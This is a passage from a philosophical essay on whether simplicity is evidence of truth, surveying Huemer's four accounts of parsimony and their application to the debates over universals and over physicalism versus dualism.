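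Velasco doubts that the conjunction rule even supports the razor of silence. Sober had argued that leaving B out reduces the risk of error, but dropping any belief does that, so the same reasoning would recommend believing nothing. Velasco thinks the important question is how probable B is. He invents creatures called "can't see ums", which fear humans and hide so well that nobody would ever have evidence of them. He thinks we should believe that they do not exist, because their prior probability is so low. He suspects that any good explanation of why it is low will turn out to be a version of Ockham's razor.

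In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) examines four accounts of why simpler theories deserve more confidence. He thinks all of them have some appeal in science, but none helps in either of two well-known philosophical disputes.

### The track record of science

The most familiar argument that simpler theories are more probable is that preferring them has worked. Scientists have discovered many truths, and the best explanation is that their methods tend to lead to the truth. Preferring simple theories is a central part of those methods, so simplicity is probably a sign of truth.

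It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to simplicity. People often cite Einstein's special theory of relativity as a success for the razor because it did without the ether, a medium that physicists had posited to carry light. But physicists also had other reasons to abandon the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ether theory needed several ad hoc patches, and that it made accurate measurements of length depend on motion through the ether, which nobody could detect. Brenner adds that simple theories are easier to think of, so complex ones have had fewer chances to succeed.

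The argument may also be circular. Bradley (2017) points out in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories* that a deceiving demon could have arranged for false theories to make accurate predictions. If we reject the demon because the theories' truth is a simpler explanation of their accuracy, we are already relying on simplicity. The same problem arises when we expect simple theories to keep succeeding. Brenner considers the hypothesis that simple theories succeed until 2050 and fail afterwards. It fits everything that has happened so far, and he can find no objection to it that does not appeal to simplicity.

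Huemer leaves open whether someone could avoid the circularity, perhaps by holding that a reliable method justifies beliefs even if its users cannot show that it is reliable. Even then, the argument would apply only to fields where preferring simpler theories has a good record, or to fields that share whatever feature makes simplicity a good guide there. The argument leaves that feature unidentified, so it cannot show whether metaphysics has it.

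### No upper limit to complexity

The *boundary asymmetry* account does not depend on history. A theory cannot posit fewer than zero entities, but however many it posits, another theory could posit more. Suppose we number the degrees of complexity 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let Cᵢ be the claim that the true theory has degree i. Exactly one of these claims is true, so

P(C₁) + P(C₂) + P(C₃) + … = 1

The probabilities cannot all be equal, since an endless sum of equal positive numbers is infinite and an endless sum of zeros is zero. They have to approach zero as complexity increases. One series that does this is

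P(Cᵢ) = 1/2ⁱ

which gives 1/2 to the simplest degree, 1/4 to the next, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

But the probabilities do not have to fall at every step. If the 1/2 and the 1/8 are swapped, degree 3 becomes four times as probable as degree 1, and the series still adds up to 1. Huemer thinks a peak at degree 3 would seem arbitrary, because we would wonder what was special about 3. This is reasonable, but it brings back the worry about circularity, because preferring a smooth curve to one with an unexplained bump looks very much like preferring simplicity.

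The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a definite series for scientific laws. He wrote each law as a differential equation and added its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients to get a number k. The law's prior probability was 2⁻ᵏ. Take two laws about a body's position s at time t:

- The body stays where it is: ds/dt = 0, so k = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the prior is 1/8.
- The body's velocity never changes: d²s/dt² = 0, so k = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the prior is 1/16.

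A body that stays where it is has a constant velocity of zero, so "it stays where it is" entails "its velocity never changes" and cannot be more probable than it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this objection to Jeffreys, and Sober agrees with him. The objection no longer applies if the 1/16 law is changed to say that the velocity is constant and not zero, because the two laws then contradict each other. Jeffreys's numbers then satisfy the rules of probability, but those rules don't require anyone to adopt his numbers.

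The account also applies only to rivals that belong to an endless series of ever more complex theories, so it does not cover a question with only two possible answers. Le Verrier's theory of one unseen planet belongs to such a series, since he could have posited two planets, three, or any number.

### More ways to be complicated

People sometimes object to the razor on the grounds that nature may well be complicated. The *numerousness* account is compatible with that possibility. Suppose there are three simple theories and five complex ones, and the truth is equally likely to be in either group. Each simple theory then has a probability of 1/2 ÷ 3 = 1/6, and each complex theory has 1/2 ÷ 5 = 1/10.

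A simple theory can be more probable than any one complex theory even if the truth is probably complex. Suppose the complex theories have a combined probability of 2/3 and the simple ones 1/3. If there are eight complex theories and two simple ones, and each group's probability is divided equally, each complex theory has a probability of 1/12 and each simple one 1/6. Huemer thinks there are usually more complex theories than simple ones, because every extra entity could have various features, and each variation makes a new theory.

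This account assumes that theories can be sorted into groups in a non-arbitrary way, that the groups of complex theories are larger, and that each group gets a roughly equal share of the probability. If the eight theories in the first example each had a probability of 1/8 instead, simplicity would make no difference. A sceptic about the razor could fairly object that anyone who sorts theories by complexity before sharing out the probability has already decided that complexity matters.

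### Riskier predictions

Huemer finds the *likelihood* account the most promising. A simple theory usually fits fewer possible results than a complex one, so it is at greater risk of being refuted and gains more support if the actual results fit it.

Suppose the simple theory S allows only the outcomes E₁ and E₂, and makes them equally probable. The complex theory C allows E₁, E₂, E₃ and E₄, and makes all four equally probable. Then

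P(E₁ | S) = 1/2 and P(E₁ | C) = 1/4

If E₁ occurs, the Bayes factor in favour of S is 2, so if the two theories started with equal probabilities, S is now at 67 per cent and its rival at 33 per cent. E₃ would have refuted S.

The same thing happens when scientists fit curves to data. A straight line, y = A + Bx, has two adjustable parameters, while a parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx², has three. For any three measurements at different values of x, some parabola passes through the points or as close to them as one likes. Three points rarely lie on a straight line. If they do, the linear theory has passed a test that the parabolic theory would have passed wherever the points fell.

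Extra entities, like extra parameters, let a theory fit a wider range of possible observations. Le Verrier could adjust the mass and orbit of one planet to explain the path of Uranus. Huemer calculates that if Le Verrier had posited 83 planets, he would have had 166 quantities to adjust and could have explained a far greater range of paths.

#### The lamp and the computer

Huemer tests the account with an everyday case. A lamp and a computer are on in someone's home, and both go off at the same moment. Either the power has failed, or the bulb has burned out and the computer has crashed. The power failure is the simpler explanation, and nearly everyone would think it more likely.

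The likelihood account explains why. A power failure would turn both devices off together, whenever it happened, but two separate faults could happen at different times. If each fault was equally likely to happen in any second of a four-hour evening, the chance of both happening in the same second would be 1 in 14,400. So the devices going off together favours a power failure by a factor of 14,400.

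Now suppose the owner leaves the lamp and computer on, flies to Hawaii for six months, and finds them both off on returning. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it is now less probable. Power failures are usually short, so one would have to be under way when the owner walked in. If the power is off for four of the roughly 4,380 hours in a typical six months, the chance of that is roughly 1 in 1,100. Over six months, a bulb may well burn out and a computer may well crash. If the chance that both happen is 40 per cent, the two faults are over 400 times as probable as the power failure.

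Huemer thinks simplicity is irrelevant in the second case, not merely outweighed. Once the owner has compared the two probabilities, adding a bonus for the simpler explanation would be arbitrary. This is good evidence for the likelihood account, which explains why the same simple explanation gets so much support in one case and none in the other.

#### When a theory includes the coincidence

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, uses an example from Sober to raise a problem. Two students hand in papers that are the same word for word. This would be unsurprising if they worked together but an extraordinary coincidence if they worked separately, so the papers strongly favour collaboration. But someone could propose that the students worked separately *and happened to write the same words*. This theory makes identical papers certain, so the papers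 do not favour collaboration over it.

Collaboration is still far more probable, but only because it was more probable before anyone read the papers. Huemer noticed a similar point about curves. The specific equations y = 7 − 2x and y = 7 − 2x + x² each make definite predictions, so neither is riskier. He replies that stating a theory more specifically raises its likelihood but lowers its prior. He thinks the parabola's prior is usually lower than the line's, because three numbers have to be right instead of two. This seems right about which theory we should believe, but it makes the likelihood account depend partly on prior probabilities.

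The account favours a simpler theory only if that theory excludes results that its rival allows, and only after someone has observed a result that the simpler theory permits. Which theory is favoured also depends on how the complex theory spreads its probability across the possible results. If C had given E₁ a probability of 0.7, E₁ would have favoured C. In *Ockham's Razors*, another review of Sober's book, Steel mentions the philosopher Kevin Kelly's complaint that such arguments rest on probabilistic assumptions that are often hard to justify and often beg the question.

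### Swinburne and Sober on justification

The English philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks that simplicity has no deeper justification and does not need one. In 1997 he wrote that it is "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "A priori" here means that we do not learn the principle from experience. He thinks a simpler theory has a higher prior probability. He doubts that the history of science shows that simpler theories predict evidence better.

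Swinburne argues, as Velasco and Brenner report, that science would be irrational without the principle. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations but make different predictions. Saying that the future will resemble the past does not help, because it will do so in some respect whatever happens. We have to decide which respect matters, and Swinburne thinks we choose the simplest.

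Brenner gives an example that supports Swinburne. If we take any theory that observation has refuted and add that gremlins make it look false, the new theory fits all the evidence. Our knowledge of the world does not easily rule out the gremlins, because according to the theory they also produced the observations from which we learned about the world. It is hard to say what is wrong with the theory except that it is needlessly complicated.

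This shows only that we would lose a lot without Swinburne's principle, not that the principle is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that an a priori defence of simplicity can be hard to distinguish from no defence at all. People who accept the principle may also disagree about how to apply it. Swinburne thinks that the existence of God is a simple hypothesis, while Velasco thinks it is much simpler to deny that God exists.

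Sober holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks simplicity matters only when it serves some other aim, and that the reason it does so varies from subject to subject. In his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he says that even a sound inference to a common cause usually depends on empirical assumptions. In the students' case, we know that two people almost never write the same long paper independently. If each had only answered "4" to 2 + 2, their identical answers would be very weak evidence of copying, although copying would still be a single explanation for both.

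Sober also defends using simplicity to judge how well a model will predict, which does not make simpler theories more probable. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how accurately a model will predict new data. In one version, we take the logarithm of the model's highest likelihood and subtract the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the logarithm is −20 for the best straight line and −19.5 for the best parabola. The line has 2 adjustable parameters and the parabola has 3, so their final scores are −22 and −22.5. The parabola fits the existing data slightly better, but we should expect the line to predict better, because some of the parabola's extra fit probably comes from random errors in the data.

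Kelly gives the razor another aim, to reach the truth efficiently. If physicists assume that a particle does not exist until they detect it, they will change their minds at most once. If they assume that it exists until a million experiments have failed to detect it, they may change their minds twice, once after the millionth failure and again if the two-millionth experiment detects it. *Occam's Razor* (2016), an online notebook page, prefers this approach to most others but finds some of its definitions less than compelling. Kelly's approach also gives little help to people who must decide what to believe now, or whose dispute no experiment will settle.

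Sober's approach works well for the students, because a teacher who suspects them of cheating does not need to prove that gremlins weren't involved. Swinburne could still ask what justifies the background knowledge that Sober relies on, since it too rests on evidence that other theories would fit. Perhaps justifying it requires some preference for simplicity. But it would not follow that simplicity should count again in every later dispute, and the owner back from Hawaii, for example, did not need to appeal to it.

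### From science to philosophy

Huemer concludes that typical philosophical disputes meet none of the conditions under which simplicity counts as evidence. Besides physicalism, his test case is the dispute about universals. Realists believe that properties such as redness exist as well as red things, and nominalists deny it. Nominalism posits less, but he thinks that none of the four accounts supports it:

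- **Track record.** Philosophers have no record of success like that of scientists, as Willard also says of metaphysicians.
- **Boundary asymmetry.** The question whether properties exist has two answers, not an endless series of them.
- **Numerousness.** One theory posits only objects, another only properties, and a third posits both. So there are fewer two-category theories than one-category theories.
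- **Likelihood.** Realists can posit a universal for any colour that anyone observes. If nominalists can explain how anything is red, they can explain the other colours too, so they take no greater risk.

He admits that this is not a proof. Someone could find another account of why simplicity matters, or other philosophical disputes that do meet the conditions.

Bradley replies that even this dispute meets some of them. There could be many categories besides objects and properties, and a prior probability should cover all the possibilities. With four possible categories, four theories posit exactly one category and six posit exactly two. If each group has a probability of 1/2, divided equally among its theories, each one-category theory gets 1/8 and each two-category theory gets 1/12.

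But this calculation leaves out theories with three or four categories. If we include them and give each of the four groups 1/4, a one-category theory gets 1/16, while the only theory with all four categories gets the whole 1/4, so the most complex theory is now the most probable. Bradley could answer that there are infinitely many possible categories. But then there are also infinitely many one-category theories, and we cannot divide their group's probability equally among them. Having infinitely many categories would let him use the boundary asymmetry account, but as we saw, that account does not show that one category is more probable than two.

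Bradley also suggests an observation that could refute nominalism. If the mass of a page separated from the page, we would have a property without an object. Bradley takes the fact that nobody has seen this happen as support for nominalism, but it can't be much support. Even if realism implied a 1 per cent chance that we would have seen such a thing by now, the Bayes factor in favour of nominalism would be only 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

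#### A dispute that fits the likelihood account

Lange has a more convincing example, but it is not about what exists. Some beliefs, such as "All bachelors are unmarried" and "There have been black dogs", can end a series of demands for reasons. The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that the first kind got this status from linguistic convention and the second from evidence. Quine thought that both kinds got it for the same reason, which is that so many of our other beliefs depend on them.

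If Carnap is right, two different sources happen to produce exactly the same status. Lange compares this to two students independently writing the same paper, and concludes that the likelihood account supports Quine. He thinks the account gives less support to the idea that all scientific explanations work in the same way. Being an explanation is a less specific status, so it would be less of a coincidence if several different things had it. There also seem to be many kinds of explanation, which makes it harder for one account to cover them all.

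This philosophical dispute answers part of Huemer's challenge, since one of his own accounts seems to apply to it. Someone who thinks that only truths by convention can be certain would object to the comparison. Sober also accepts a few philosophical uses of parsimony. He argues that the evils we observe favour the hypothesis that there is no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, because those evils are more likely if no such God exists.

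#### Brenner's charge of arbitrariness

Brenner argues that anyone who takes simplicity as a sign of truth in science should also do so in metaphysics, unless they can point to a relevant difference. He does not try to show that metaphysical disputes meet Huemer's conditions. There is no sharp boundary between science and metaphysics. For instance, biologists who ask whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups often have to consider what it takes for parts to make up a whole.

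One proposed difference between science and metaphysics is that scientists only stay silent about unnecessary entities, while metaphysicians deny that they exist. Brenner answers that biologists reject the view that living things have several independent origins in favour of a single common ancestor, largely because that explains their shared traits more simply.

Another suggestion is that scientists use simplicity only after experiments have eliminated most of the candidate theories. But infinitely many possible theories survive any finite set of experiments, so Brenner does not see why eliminating some theories first should make simplicity a better guide to the rest.

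Willard objects that the step from science to metaphysics is circular, because it assumes that nature is uniform on the grounds that a uniform nature is simpler. Brenner replies that he relies instead on the principle that we should not treat two cases differently unless we can say how they differ.

His shorter answer to Huemer is that the accounts that supposedly justify simplicity in science are not good arguments there either, so it hardly matters that they also fail in metaphysics. He thinks there are no good general arguments for simplicity, apart from the conjunction rule and similar special cases.

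This goes too far when applied to the likelihood account. That account may not justify our trust in simplicity from scratch, but it does explain why we should blame a power failure when the lamp and computer go off together, but not when we find both off after a six-month absence. The relevant difference is whether the simpler theory made a riskier prediction that turned out to be correct. Both cases are empirical, so the difference is not between science and metaphysics. Someone who trusts simplicity only for this reason can decline to use it in the dispute about universals without being arbitrary.

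Brenner's argument works better against people who value simplicity for its own sake. If they reject the gremlins just because gremlins are an unnecessary complication, it would be odd for them to say that unnecessary universals do not count against realism at all. They would have some reason to favour nominalism, other things being equal. But Brenner does not claim that such a reason is usually enough to justify believing a metaphysical theory, and his argument does not establish how strong it is. Someone following his advice might move from even odds to 11 to 10 in favour of nominalism, or to 10 to 1.

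## Both rules in the dispute over mind and brain

Huemer's other test case for the razor is the dispute between physicalists and dualists, who also disagree about which of them bears the burden of proof. Physicalists hold that everything, including conscious experience, either is physical or follows necessarily from what is physical. Dualists deny this. *Substance dualists*, such as Descartes, believe that minds are non-physical things. Most dualists today are *property dualists*, who need not believe in souls but think that the way an experience feels, such as how a lemon drop tastes, is a non-physical property.

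### What both sides can accept

Both sides can accept that mental states go together with brain states. Property dualists usually think that feelings arise from the brain according to laws of nature. Gertler, in *Dualism*, compares this to a séance. If lighting candles and reciting certain words always summoned a ghost, the ghost would depend on physical events in a lawful way, but it would not have to be physical.

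The two sides disagree about whether the connection between mind and brain could have been different. Gertler's example of a necessary connection is ice in a glass, which has to keep its shape given the structure of water molecules and the forces between them. Physicalists think that pain depends on the brain in this way, or that pain is a brain state. Dualists think that the same brain could have existed without any pain if the laws of nature had been different. Even a perfect correlation would not settle the matter, because observation cannot establish whether the correlation had to hold.

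Among those who accept the correlation between mind and brain, physicalists add that it could not have been otherwise, and dualists add that it could. The razor of silence favours neither side, because someone who uses it asserts the correlation without adding either claim.

### Smart's argument from correlation

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1959) argued in *Sensations and Brain Processes* that sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. He did much to motivate this *identity theory*, though he did not invent it, as Polger points out in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*. Smart resisted the idea of non-physical sensations "mainly because of Occam's razor". As he saw it, scientists were coming to explain everything about living things in physical terms except, it seemed, consciousness. Saying that sensations are correlated with brain processes did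 not help, because it treats them as two things. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not "Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes the burglar".

Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Every kind of mental state goes with a kind of brain state.
2. The most parsimonious explanation is that they are the same state.
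3. So they probably are.

Smart also appealed to elegance. A dualist needs extra basic laws that link brains to sensations. Smart expected any such laws to relate simple things such as particles, and he could not believe in a law that tied a sensation to an arrangement of billions of neurons. He borrowed the term "nomological danglers" from the philosopher Herbert Feigl for sensations that hang from the rest of nature by such laws. But he admitted that this part of his case was "largely a confession of faith". Huemer notes that Smart later had second thoughts about his appeal to simplicity.

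Huemer agrees with Sober's 1981 remark that an identity theorist is not really using the razor, because he does not deny the existence of anything his opponent believes in. This does not seem to follow, since someone who learns that the Morning Star is the Evening Star does not deny that either exists, but now believes in one planet instead of two.

### Papineau's argument from causes

David Papineau's argument of 2002 starts from what experiences do instead of what they accompany. Gertler sets it out roughly as follows:

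1. Some conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not always have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So those experiences are identical with some of the physical causes.

Suppose someone touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls her hand away. The pain made her hand move, and so did the firing of her neurons. Unless these were two separate causes, the pain was part of what happened in her neurons.

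The second premise gets its support from science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces opinion about it to the seventeenth century, when many philosophers held that only a collision could change the motion of matter. Leibniz saw that, if so, Descartes's non-material mind could not move the body.

The other two premises depend partly on parsimony. *Epiphenomenalists* reject the first, because they think the brain causes pain but pain causes nothing physical. Papineau concedes that observation does not rule out their view. According to Lycan, Papineau argues that if both views fit the data equally well, scientific method favours the simpler one over a view that has conscious states "dangling impotently from the brain states".

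Lycan thinks that the third premise has no better support. In Gertler's example, two alarm clocks go off together, and either would have been enough to wake the sleeper. Pain and neurons might likewise each be enough to move the hand. Two alarms that always rang together by chance would be suspicious, but a dualist can say that a law of nature makes the pain accompany the neurons, so there is no coincidence to explain. Lycan finds this view "silly and stupid", but says he has no evidence against it apart from its extravagance.

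David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong tried to reach the same conclusion without the razor. They argued that pain is by definition whatever state results from injury and makes people wince, and that neuroscientists have discovered that a brain state fits this definition. Richard Brandt had doubted that the identity theory was clearly more economical than a certain kind of dualism. In a footnote to his 1966 paper on the theory, Lewis called himself "invulnerable" to this objection. Lycan replies that the argument assumes that only one state fits the definition. If a brain state and a non-physical state both fit, the definition does not pick out the brain state alone. The only objection to positing both is again that one would be enough, which is an appeal to the razor.

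Most physicalists do not accept Papineau's conclusion. They think that creatures with very different brains could feel pain, so pain cannot be one kind of brain state. They say instead that brain states necessitate pain, but this makes pain and the brain state two things again. Gertler points out that these physicalists then also face the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's question of what is left for pain to cause, given what the brain state already causes. They also lose the advantage of positing fewer things. They can still claim to posit fewer *fundamental* things, but that counts as an advantage only if we accept Schaffer's Laser, which many defenders of the razor reject.

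### Lycan's reply to both arguments

Lycan defended dualism in the paper even though he had been a materialist for forty years and had no intention of changing his mind. He had come to think that the arguments did not favour materialism and that his confidence in it went beyond his evidence.

He agrees that simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory, but calls it "a very posterior reason", which can break the tie only when nearly all else is equal. Dualists deny that it is, because they think some facts about experience do not fit physicalism at all.

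The best-known example is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical facts. David Chalmers uses the example of a *zombie*, which is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. He argues that if we find nothing incoherent in the idea, the physical facts do not guarantee consciousness.

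Many physicalists answer that Mary only gains a new way of thinking about a physical fact she already knew, and that something can be conceivable without being possible. These answers need separate arguments, because the razor cannot show that Mary learns nothing new.

Smart's work supports Lycan on this point. Smart considered the objection that even if sensations are brain processes, they might have non-physical *properties*, such as the yellowness of an after-image. He was less sure of his answer to this objection than to any other. He proposed that when someone reports an orange after-image, she means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. Her report is "topic-neutral" because it implies neither that this something is physical nor that it is non-physical. Commenting on the philosopher Galen Strawson, Smart (2006) still called this idea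 "absolutely vital", because without it the identity theorist would end up with property dualism. His argument from the razor therefore needs a successful account of what people mean when they describe their experiences.

Lycan's second complaint is that no one has found the correlations in Smart's first step. He borrows an example from Daniel Dennett: the people who believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square have something in common, but it cannot be a kind of brain state that neuroscientists could describe, because there are no "Frenchman" neurons. This damages Smart's argument less than it seems to, because, as Lycan says in a footnote, Smart never claimed such correlations for beliefs, and they are more plausible for pains and after-images.

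Lycan's claim about the *order* in which to consider simplicity is also open to question. If the simpler theory has a higher prior probability, one can count simplicity at the start, since the terms of Bayes's theorem can be multiplied in any order. Suppose simplicity makes the prior odds 4 to 1 in favour of physicalism. If the facts about experience favour dualism by a factor of 2, the odds are still 2 to 1 for physicalism. If they favour it by a factor of 10, the odds are 5 to 2 for dualism. A physicalist may therefore count simplicity first, but cannot say which theory is more probable until somebody has judged cases like Mary's. Lycan's practical conclusion holds even if simplicity is more than a tie-breaker.

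### Huemer's test

The prior of 4 to 1 was made up. Huemer doubts that physicalism deserves any bonus for simplicity, because he finds no support for one in the track record of science or in the structure of the possible theories. Theories that posit one basic kind of state outnumber dualism, since they include physicalism, idealism (everything is mental), and neutral monism (mind and matter are both forms of something more basic).

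That leaves the likelihood account, on which a simpler theory gains support when the evidence fits it but could more easily have contradicted it than its rival. To apply this account, Huemer asks what each side could adjust to fit the evidence. Dualists can adjust their laws. If pain occurs with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use as a stock example, they say that a law connects the two. Physicalists can adjust their claims about what is identical to what, or about what necessitates what, and say that pain *is* the firing of C-fibres. If scientists had found that pain occurred with some other process, each side would have substituted that process and kept its theory.

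Physicalism in general does not imply that the brain is the important organ for the mind. *J. J. C. Smart, Materialism and Occam's Razor* (1976) notes that a materialist could hold that sensations are processes in the heart or the liver.

Huemer considers two findings that might seem to refute physicalism but not dualism. One is a brain event that no known physical cause explains. A physicalist could posit an unknown physical cause, as physicists have done before, although this might be implausible. In any case, Huemer says, physicalism would gain support only if a complete account of the brain contained no such events, and nobody has a complete account.

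The other is a failure to find kinds of mental state that match kinds of physical state. But most physicalists already expect different brains to produce the same experience. They only have to hold that two people in exactly the same physical state would be in the same mental state. No experiment could refute this, since nobody can check that two people are physically identical down to the last particle. If two people seemed identical but felt different things, a physicalist could attribute this to a physical difference too small to detect.

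#### The best physicalist answer

Huemer asks which correlations between mind and body each theory could explain, but a physicalist can point to the existence of any such correlations. Physicalists could accept that pain is in the liver rather than the brain, but unlike many dualists, they could not accept that it depends on nothing in the body. If the mind were separate from the brain, a drunk person might still reason clearly and only slur their speech.

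In a textbook that Lycan quotes, Paul Churchland argues that if the brain only supplied the mind with sensations and carried out its decisions, reason, emotion and consciousness should survive most brain damage, but they do not. Lycan replies that no dualist ever said the mind depends on the brain so little, and that Descartes knew how closely it does. Perhaps the mind needs the brain for reasoning as most people need a calculator for hard sums.

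That reply saves dualism from refutation, but it resembles the suggestion that two students worked separately and happened to write the same words. If a dualist builds the mind's dependence on the brain into his theory, the theory predicts the evidence as well as physicalism does, but he has to ask how probable this version of dualism was before considering the evidence.

Suppose someone who knew nothing about the brain began with even odds between physicalism and dualism. Within dualism, she gave 40 per cent to a mind that depends closely on the brain and 60 per cent to one that can think without it. She then learns about strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol. For simplicity, let this evidence be certain on physicalism and on the first kind of dualism, and impossible on the second:

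P(evidence | physicalism) = 1

P(evidence | dualism) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

The Bayes factor is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which raises physicalism from 50 to about 71 per cent.

This answer does not rely on a general preference for simple theories, and it uses evidence we already have. But its strength depends on the 40 per cent figure. A property dualist may say that he always expected feelings to follow the brain closely, and if he puts this version at 95 per cent, the factor is only about 1.05. It is hard to say who is right, because everyone now discussing the question already knows what alcohol does.

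One can treat the second premise of Papineau's argument in a similar way. If non-physical minds moved matter, scientists might have noticed something in the brain that physics did not explain. Their failure to do so counts against such minds, but only to the extent that they were likely to have noticed by now. If the chance of noticing was 20 per cent, and there was no chance of a false alarm, the Bayes factor for minds that move matter is 0.8. The chance may well be that low, since nobody can trace all the causes of a single decision through billions of neurons. Better experiments could raise it. However high the chance, the failure does not count against epiphenomenalists, who agree that physics is complete.

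### Whether dualists have a heavier burden

Gertler suspects that physicalism's greater simplicity is the main reason people feel that dualists have more to prove. She accepts that physicalism might have fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws. But simplicity matters only if both theories account for the data, and the arguments about Mary and zombies are meant to show that physicalism does not.

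A physicalist might answer that simplicity matters so much that we should distrust any data that threaten it, including what people seem to learn about their experiences by attending to them. Gertler objects that this assumes a connection between simplicity and truth that may be impossible to justify. She cites Sober, who wrote in 2009 that the parsimony argument for the identity theory makes sense if the aim is accurate prediction, but that he knew of no way to connect it with truth.

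Physicalists can defend a low prior for dualism without appealing to simplicity. People once doubted that chemistry could explain life, but biologists have since used it to explain a great deal of life, so we might expect consciousness to get a physical explanation too. Gertler's account of physical science suggests a reply. Scientists explain ice, photosynthesis and the orbits of planets by describing how their parts fit together and affect each other. Dualists say that how a tickle feels is the one thing such a description leaves out. If so, success with everything else is weaker evidence against dualism than it seems, but it still counts, because people have been wrong before about what science could never explain.

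Physicalists also have a burden of proof, because they claim that a physical duplicate of a conscious person *could not* lack consciousness. Seeing a cat on a mat shows that cats can be on mats, but no number of observations shows that something is impossible. Gertler concludes that physicalists rely on armchair reasoning as much as dualists do.

Not every theory that she counts as dualist is less simple, either. Some philosophers, following Russell, hold that physics describes only how matter behaves, and that the qualities found in experience belong to matter's inner nature. Such a theory can have few basic kinds and few laws, though many of its supporters would dispute whether it is dualism.

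#### Deviatko on unequal standards

Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, argues that philosophers do hold dualists to a stricter standard. He thinks this is partly fair because the success of natural science makes it extraordinary to claim that something non-physical exists, and Sagan's rule requires extraordinary evidence for such claims. He thinks the argument about Mary is the right kind of evidence, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

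Deviatko's main example of unequal treatment is Jackson's later argument against his own conclusion, which Deviatko takes from Howard Robinson's reconstruction. If Mary learns a non-physical fact, and every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then the feel of her experience has no physical effects. Jackson came to find that incredible. He thought the success of science obliges us to accept the principle about causes, so he concluded that something must be wrong with the argument about Mary. Deviatko objects that Jackson relied on the principle without arguing for it, while dualists had to argue for every step. The principle is a philosophical claim that goes beyond what scientists have observed, and some philosophers reject it.

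This difference may be only partly one of standards, since any claim with a low prior probability needs stronger evidence to meet the same standard. Deviatko's complaint applies better to the prior. If a physicalist gives dualism a low prior because he is sure that all causes of physical events are physical, he should be ready to defend that claim as carefully as dualists defend theirs. Deviatko concludes only that philosophers should treat dualism as a serious rival, not that the two theories are equally probable.

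#### Bogardus on how things seem

Bogardus (2012), in *Undefeated dualism*, puts the burden on physicalists instead. In his thought experiment, someone in terrible pain watches their own brain through a perfect scanner. They attend to the pain and think "this", then look at the brain activity and think "that". It seems obvious to Bogardus that the pain is not the brain activity. Many physicalists report the same impression, including Papineau, who admits that people find it almost impossible to shake off. Bogardus holds that we should believe what seems true unless we have a *defeater*, a reason to give it up, so without one we should be dualists.

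Papineau offers a defeater. When we think about pain by imagining it, we call up a faint copy of the feeling, which we don't do when we think about C-fibres. So the thought of C-fibres seems to leave the pain out, even if both thoughts are about the same thing. Bogardus replies that this reasoning would also make us doubt that pain and euphoria are different, which nobody should doubt, because imagining them also calls up different feelings. But Papineau can treat that case separately, because there we are comparing two feelings, whereas with C-fibres we are comparing a feeling with a thought that calls up no feeling.

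Bogardus has a second example that fits this description better. He overhears friends discussing Smith's favourite colour, which he does not know, and names it "Kevin". Thinking of Kevin brings no colour to mind, yet Kevin does not seem to him to be different from red. This shows that a missing feeling is not always enough to make two things seem different, though it may be enough when one of them is the brain.

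Bogardus also doubts that a direct argument for physicalism could overcome the impression. The premises would have to be more obvious, taken together, than dualism is. Suppose that each of Papineau's three premises has a probability of 90 per cent and that they are independent. The chance that all are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

Anyone who accepts these figures can assign dualism a probability of at most 27 per cent. But someone who is 95 per cent sure of dualism must assign the three premises together a probability of at most 5 per cent. Both people are consistent. Bogardus advises the dualist to suspect "some catch in the argument", even if she cannot find it. Smart had said in 1959 that if philosophical arguments seemed to force him to accept non-physical sensations, he "would suspect a catch in the argument".

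Each side can use Bogardus's rule to keep its own view, because Smart found non-physical sensations as incredible as Bogardus finds the claim that sensations are brain processes. The rule may determine where each of them starts, but it gives neither of them a reason he could offer the other.

Dualism also becomes less obvious when one works it out in detail. It seems true that pain is not brain activity, but it also seems true that pain makes people cry out. If physics is complete, the dualist has to say either that pain does not cause the cry or that the neurons would have caused it anyway. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* starts from the premise that every detailed theory of mind conflicts with common sense somewhere. If that is right, the impression that supports dualism is one of several that conflict, and every theory has to reject at least one of them.

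### The idealist's claim to posit least

An idealist can tell both sides that they posit too much. Physicalists and dualists agree that experiences exist, and both add a physical world outside all minds. Philonous would keep the experiences and drop that physical world. On his view, a brain is a collection of ideas, such as those a surgeon has when she opens a skull. Idealism, like physicalism, posits one basic kind of thing, and an idealist can add that nobody in this dispute doubts that this kind exists.

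The physicalist can answer that the idealist posits fewer things but needs more laws. Suppose someone lights a tall candle, leaves the room for an hour and comes back to find a short one. The ordinary explanation is that the wax went on burning. If only human experience exists, no candle was burning during that hour, and the idealist needs a law linking the sight of a tall candle directly to the sight of a short one. He needs other laws for every fire, tide and growing tree that nobody watches. Berkeley could say that God went on perceiving the candle, but then God's mind has to contain an idea for every stage of its burning, and the idealist posits about as many things as the physicalist, plus God.

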